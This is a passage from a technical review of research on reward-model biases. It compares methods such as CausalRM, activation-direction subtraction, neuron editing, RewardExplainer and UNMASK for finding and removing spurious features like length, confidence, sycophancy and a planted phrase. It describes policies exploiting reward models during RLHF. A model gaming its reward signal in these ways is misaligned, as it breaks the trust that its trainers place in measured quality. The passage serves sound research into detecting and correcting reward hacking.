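| InfoRM | 70.8% | 59.8% | 4.0 points | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 62.3% | 1.7 points | 74.0% | 89.6% |

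CausalRM scored highest in every column, although GoalRM came within 1.5 points of it in mathematics after RLHF. Qwen3-Max, a language model, judged the policies' answers in familiar conversations. It preferred the answer from the policy trained with CausalRM in 54.8% of cases and the answer from the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 12.1%. Two other judges also favoured CausalRM over each of the alternatives.

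The reward model InfoRM collapsed in mathematics in a way that few designers would have listed in advance. As training continued, the language model often wrote incomplete solutions without the required final answer, while InfoRM's predicted reward diverged from the actual results. Yang and colleagues used the settings that InfoRM's developers recommend, but they were testing a competitor to their own method, so the collapse may not be typical.

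They also checked whether CausalRM responds to correctness, which tests of invariance alone cannot show. When they changed only the final answer of a correct solution to a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model and 29.1% for InfoRM. Correcting a wrong final answer raised CausalRM's score in 86.6% of cases. Its lower sensitivity to length therefore doesn't come from ignoring the solution.

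### What would move a bias to the non-causal part?

These results are hard to explain from the objective, which gives a bias no clear reason to end up in $z_n$. (The argument in this paragraph and the next is original to this report.) Suppose that annotators often prefer longer answers. Length then helps the reward head, so the preference loss favours keeping it in $z_c$. Length would also help the adversarial head, so the adversarial term pushes it out of $z_n$. The reconstruction term requires length to be recorded, but either part will do, and the bottleneck penalises recording it in either. The objective therefore separates features that predict preference from features that don't, and a spurious feature belongs to the first group.

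The planted phrase should have been especially hard to exclude from $z_c$, because few legitimate features could predict the label as well as it did. It appeared in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If these appearances were independent, exactly one answer contained the phrase in 68% of the training pairs, and in 94% of those pairs it was the preferred answer.

Yang and colleagues prove that the true causal part can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, but only under assumptions that resemble those of IRM. The data must come from several environments in which the spurious features vary enough, and the learned $z_c$ must have the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's training objective does not include environments, so it does not enforce the second condition. Enforcing it would require someone to supply environment labels, which is the kind of advance specification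 the method was meant to avoid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causes from observational preference data is an open problem in general.

Their ablations, which removed one component at a time, show that the non-causal part contributes. Removing the adversarial head lowered accuracy on familiar conversations with the phrase from 70.6% to 67.3%, and raised the variation in average score between answers of different lengths from 0.03 to 0.13. Removing the bottleneck on $z_n$ lowered accuracy with the phrase to 63.9%, while removing the bottleneck on $z_c$ lowered it by only half a point. Since the reward head never reads $z_n$, these components must work indirectly, by changing the language model that produces $h$ or by changing what $z_c$ has to contribute to the reconstruction. The ablations do not show that information about the phrase moved into $z_n$. Trying to predict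 the phrase or the length of an answer from $z_c$ and $z_n$ separately would test this.

The benefit of splitting the representation is also less certain than it looks. The ablation without the split reports exactly the same accuracies as the InfoRM baseline on all 13 test sets, which suggests that they are the same models. If so, the comparison changed the bottleneck weight as well as the split, because the InfoRM baseline used a weight of 0.1 and CausalRM used 0.001. The weaker bottleneck could account for some of the difference in their results.

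Yang and colleagues checked CausalRM's invariance on only two biases, length and the planted phrase. Both were already known, although CausalRM's training did not specify them. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that InfoRM, RRM and WARM (which averages the weights of several reward models) still gave higher scores to answers containing a particular keyword.

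## Can unlisted biases be discovered and then removed?

Crome and CausalRM are designed to make a reward model robust without a list of biases. Other researchers keep a list but add to it by looking for biases in a trained model or its data, and then correct the ones they find. The list then depends on where the candidate biases come from and who decides which are spurious.

### Testing strong reward models one bias at a time

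*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models. Four were recent, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and the fifth was a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, an older language model. The researchers thought of the possible biases themselves and designed a test for each.

To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems. For each problem they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that judges only correctness should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not it is padded. The table shows how often each model did so, before and after a correction that the next part explains:

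| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer | Short, corrected model | Padded, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model favoured padding, while all four newer models penalised it. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, which seems to have overcorrected the bias. Its direction also depends on the task, since three of the four newer models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers when comparing responses to the same open-ended instruction. A designer who lists length as a spurious feature therefore still has to find out which way to correct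 for it.

The models were also biased towards confident answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. When both answers were wrong, the models usually chose the confident one. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged version of a wrong answer 0.7% of the time.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers had the user suggest an answer. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, a wrong suggestion led it to prefer the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

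Two of the biases were new for reward models. One was answer order. The newer models favoured the first option in a list, and the DeBERTa model favoured the last. When a mathematics question listed the options in a sentence, accuracy differed by 4 to 37 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last.

The other is model style. The researchers measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The test did not control for quality, so part of the correlation may reflect better answers rather than style.

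### Subtracting a direction from the representation

The correction requires examples that differ in the bias, such as padded and unpadded solutions. The researchers averaged the model's internal representation over each kind and took the difference, which gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted that direction from the representation $h$ of every new answer:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

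Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of $h$ along $p$. This needs no retraining and only a few hundred examples, but it also deletes anything else the model encodes along that direction.

The average gap between short and padded answers shrank from 18.5 points to 3.8, and the penalty for hedging almost disappeared. The effect on answer order was uneven. On mathematics questions with the options in a sentence, the gap fell from 37 to 9 points in the DeBERTa model but only from 24 to 19 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

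The correction also removed some useful information. When Skywork-Llama-8B could identify the right answer to a mathematics question, it had always correctly ranked the direct version above the hedged one. After the correction, it did so only 60% of the time. In a related test, the researchers labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

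With several corrections combined, general accuracy fell slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2, and no model lost more than 1.9 points. The paper's significance test shows only that the loss is below 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems. There, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model.

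The correction did not work well for sycophancy. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, removing the direction for agreement cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B gave in to a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also cut the rate at which a correct suggestion helped, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Agreement with right and wrong users seems to lie along the same direction, so subtracting it reduces both.

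*One Bias After Another* also classes model style as resistant, but the evidence is weaker. Removing one direction lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for recognising style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The range for length after removal was 0.51–0.77, yet the paper counts length as correctable.

The reported tests measure how each correction affects general accuracy and the bias it targets. They don't show whether correcting for length bias, for example, makes a model more sycophantic.

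### Editing neurons for five listed features

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, also correct a trained reward model without retraining it, but they list the biases in advance instead of trying to discover them. The list contains length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They use 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. When the model scores a new answer, they replace each of these neurons' activity with its median, so that it no longer varies with the feature.

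The neuron edits did not lower overall accuracy, but they also changed very little in one of the two reward models, FsfairX. On RewardBench pairs in which the better answer is shorter, they raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%, whereas a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids the penalty's losses on pairs in which the better answer is longer. The penalty lowered FsfairX's accuracy on those pairs by 1.7 points, but it raised the model's overall accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 0.1 for the edits. The edits affected fewer than 0.1% of the model's neurons.

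The edits did more for GRM, a smaller reward model. The researchers used its scores to train Llama-3-8B and compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The edits raised the win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, and the length-adjusted rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. The length penalty raised the adjusted rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the unadjusted rate to 40.2%.

When the researchers used GRM's scores to train Gemma-2-9B, the length penalty also increased a bias it did not target. The average number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.66, whereas the edits for all five features left it at 0.49. The penalty had no such effect with FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suggest, from example answers, that their method can also reduce list formatting, which they had not targeted, but they acknowledge that its effect beyond the five listed biases is unclear.

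### Learning to explain a reward model's scores

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose the biases. It reads two answers along with the information that a particular reward model scored one higher, and describes in words what might have earned the higher score. Training has three stages:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of answers, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
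2. The explainer proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs. Another language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward model's score and the second lowers it.
3. The explainer trains on comparisons between explanations that passed and explanations that failed.

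On new pairs scored by FsfairX, 48.4% of one trained explainer's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 32.3% before the third stage and 35.6% for GPT-4o. The test counts any change in the expected direction, however small. If the two edits moved the scores up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass.

A behaviour that passes isn't necessarily spurious either. In one published example, the question is why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and a good reward model should score the corrected answer higher.

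To separate biases from good judgement, He and colleagues kept only explanations that passed in both directions and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining candidates. From 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six mechanisms. The paper illustrates them with changes to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy", in reply to a question about a model that had previously scored 68%:

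| Mechanism | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same claim in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and adds formal wording |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the earlier 68% before answering |
| Scope broadening | Brings up precision and recall, which the user had not asked about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
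| Quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence of roughly 80–90% |

These are more specific than an entry such as "length" or "confidence". But the search was less open than the paper suggests when it describes the method as needing no predefined bias categories. The first-stage instructions to GPT-4o named unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, structure, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts, and at least three of the six mechanisms closely match items on that list. About a fifth of the training pairs also came from data sets about known kinds of reward hacking.

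The sample of 50 pairs is also small. A behaviour that affects 1% of pairs has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 random ones, and even if it appears, it will go unnoticed unless the model and the human disagree on that pair. Reinforcement learning could still amplify such a behaviour.

### Retraining on the discovered mechanisms

He and colleagues then retrained each reward model on pairs in which GPT-4o had inserted a discovered mechanism into the rejected answer. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the mechanism was present and that the preferred answer was still better. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 pairs remained from about 3,000. The researchers mixed them with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and compared the result with training on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench measure resistance to biases, and JudgeBench measures general accuracy:

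| Reward model and training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 70.2% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| FsfairX, ordinary pairs | 74.8% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| FsfairX, discovered mechanisms | 77.8% | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, original | 70.2% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, ordinary pairs | 76.2% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, discovered mechanisms | 78.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% |
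| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, original | 76.9% | 75.8% | 70.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, ordinary pairs | 77.6% | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, discovered mechanisms | 78.0% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

Ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the gain on RewardHackBench. The discovered mechanisms contributed more on JudgeBiasBench, except with the Skywork model, which hardly improved on either benchmark. General accuracy rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX but fell by 1.3 for RM-Mistral-7B and by 0.4 for the Skywork model.

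It is also unclear whether the gains came from removing the six mechanisms. Most of the six concern wording and presentation, but the retrained RM-Mistral-7B did slightly worse in the surface and style categories of RewardHackBench than the version trained on ordinary pairs. It did about 5 points better on broken reasoning and off-topic answers and 6 points better on sycophancy. The training may have carried over to other biases, or the edited pairs may have taught the model to judge content more carefully, whichever mechanism was inserted. Retraining on edits that insert unrelated changes would help separate these explanations.

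### Searching with executable patterns

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches the training data of text classifiers for surface patterns. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so every pattern can be checked automatically on every example. One pattern for natural language inference is that the two sentences share more than two words.

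On MNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. A statistical test then kept only the patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. The test measures association by the odds ratio, which is 3 if the odds of a label are three times as high when the pattern is present. A further ranking left ten patterns, including the known problems of word overlap and negation.

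An association in the data does not show that a model uses the pattern. For the causal check, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model checked the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. They counted a pattern as used by the classifier if removing it reliably lowered the probability of the associated label. Nine of the ten patterns passed this test on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points.

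The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. But the pattern's average effect of 7.4 points was larger than that of two patterns that passed on BERT, and it occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

The causal check was most useful on film reviews. The statistical test selected words such as "awesome" and "worst", which are legitimate evidence of sentiment. When the edits removed these words but kept the sentiment, none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect on BERT's predictions.

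Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to divide the training data into groups for several existing correction methods. With BERT, the best result on HANS was 65.0%, a gain of 12.6 points, and accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. A method that erased the patterns' directions from the representation, much like the linear correction for reward models, lowered accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points.

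### Preference data without a model to check

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, where each example has a preferred and a rejected answer. In the safety category, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred answer. Length and formatting were associated with rejection in the category that tests whether an answer stays on topic. Markdown headers predicted the label in the factuality category, and an instructional opening predicted it in mathematics. In the precise instruction-following category, none of 95 candidate patterns survived.

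This part of the study did not include a reward model, so it had no causal check. Because RewardBench 2 is a test set, the patterns show how a reward model could score well on it without judging content, but not that any reward model has learned to do so. Some of the patterns may not be spurious, since refusing a dangerous request is often the right answer, and no later step here could filter such patterns out.

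The search covers only features that a line of code can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses topic, general style and features that depend on meaning. It can count headings or find "you are right", but recognising that an answer endorses a user's mistake requires knowing that the user is mistaken. The explainer from He et al. could describe that behaviour in words, but whether it counts as a bias then depends on human preferences and a language model's judgement.

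### How much a search misses

The toxic-comment dataset CivilComments allows a rare check on how complete a search is, because people had already labelled eight demographic groups in it. The ten patterns from Ravuru and Srivastava's search mentioned six of the eight groups, but not "male" or "female". A simpler search for single words that predict toxicity returned only insults and found none of the groups.

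The corrected classifier was also tested on data that included the two missing groups. Retraining BERT's last layer raised accuracy in the worst of 16 combinations of group and label from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as earlier work had achieved with hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Because even the worst combination reached 71.8%, accuracy on comments that mention men or women was at least that high, but the paper's main results don't show whether the correction raised or lowered it.

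In a comparable test for reward models, researchers would withhold a known bias, such as sycophancy, from the search's instructions and training data. They could then record whether the search finds it, and measure it before and after correcting the other biases. Neither He and colleagues nor *One Bias After Another* reports such a test. The before-and-after measurement matters even if the search fails, because Alavi's experiments with PEEL showed that correcting some spurious features can lower accuracy when one that the search missed is misleading.
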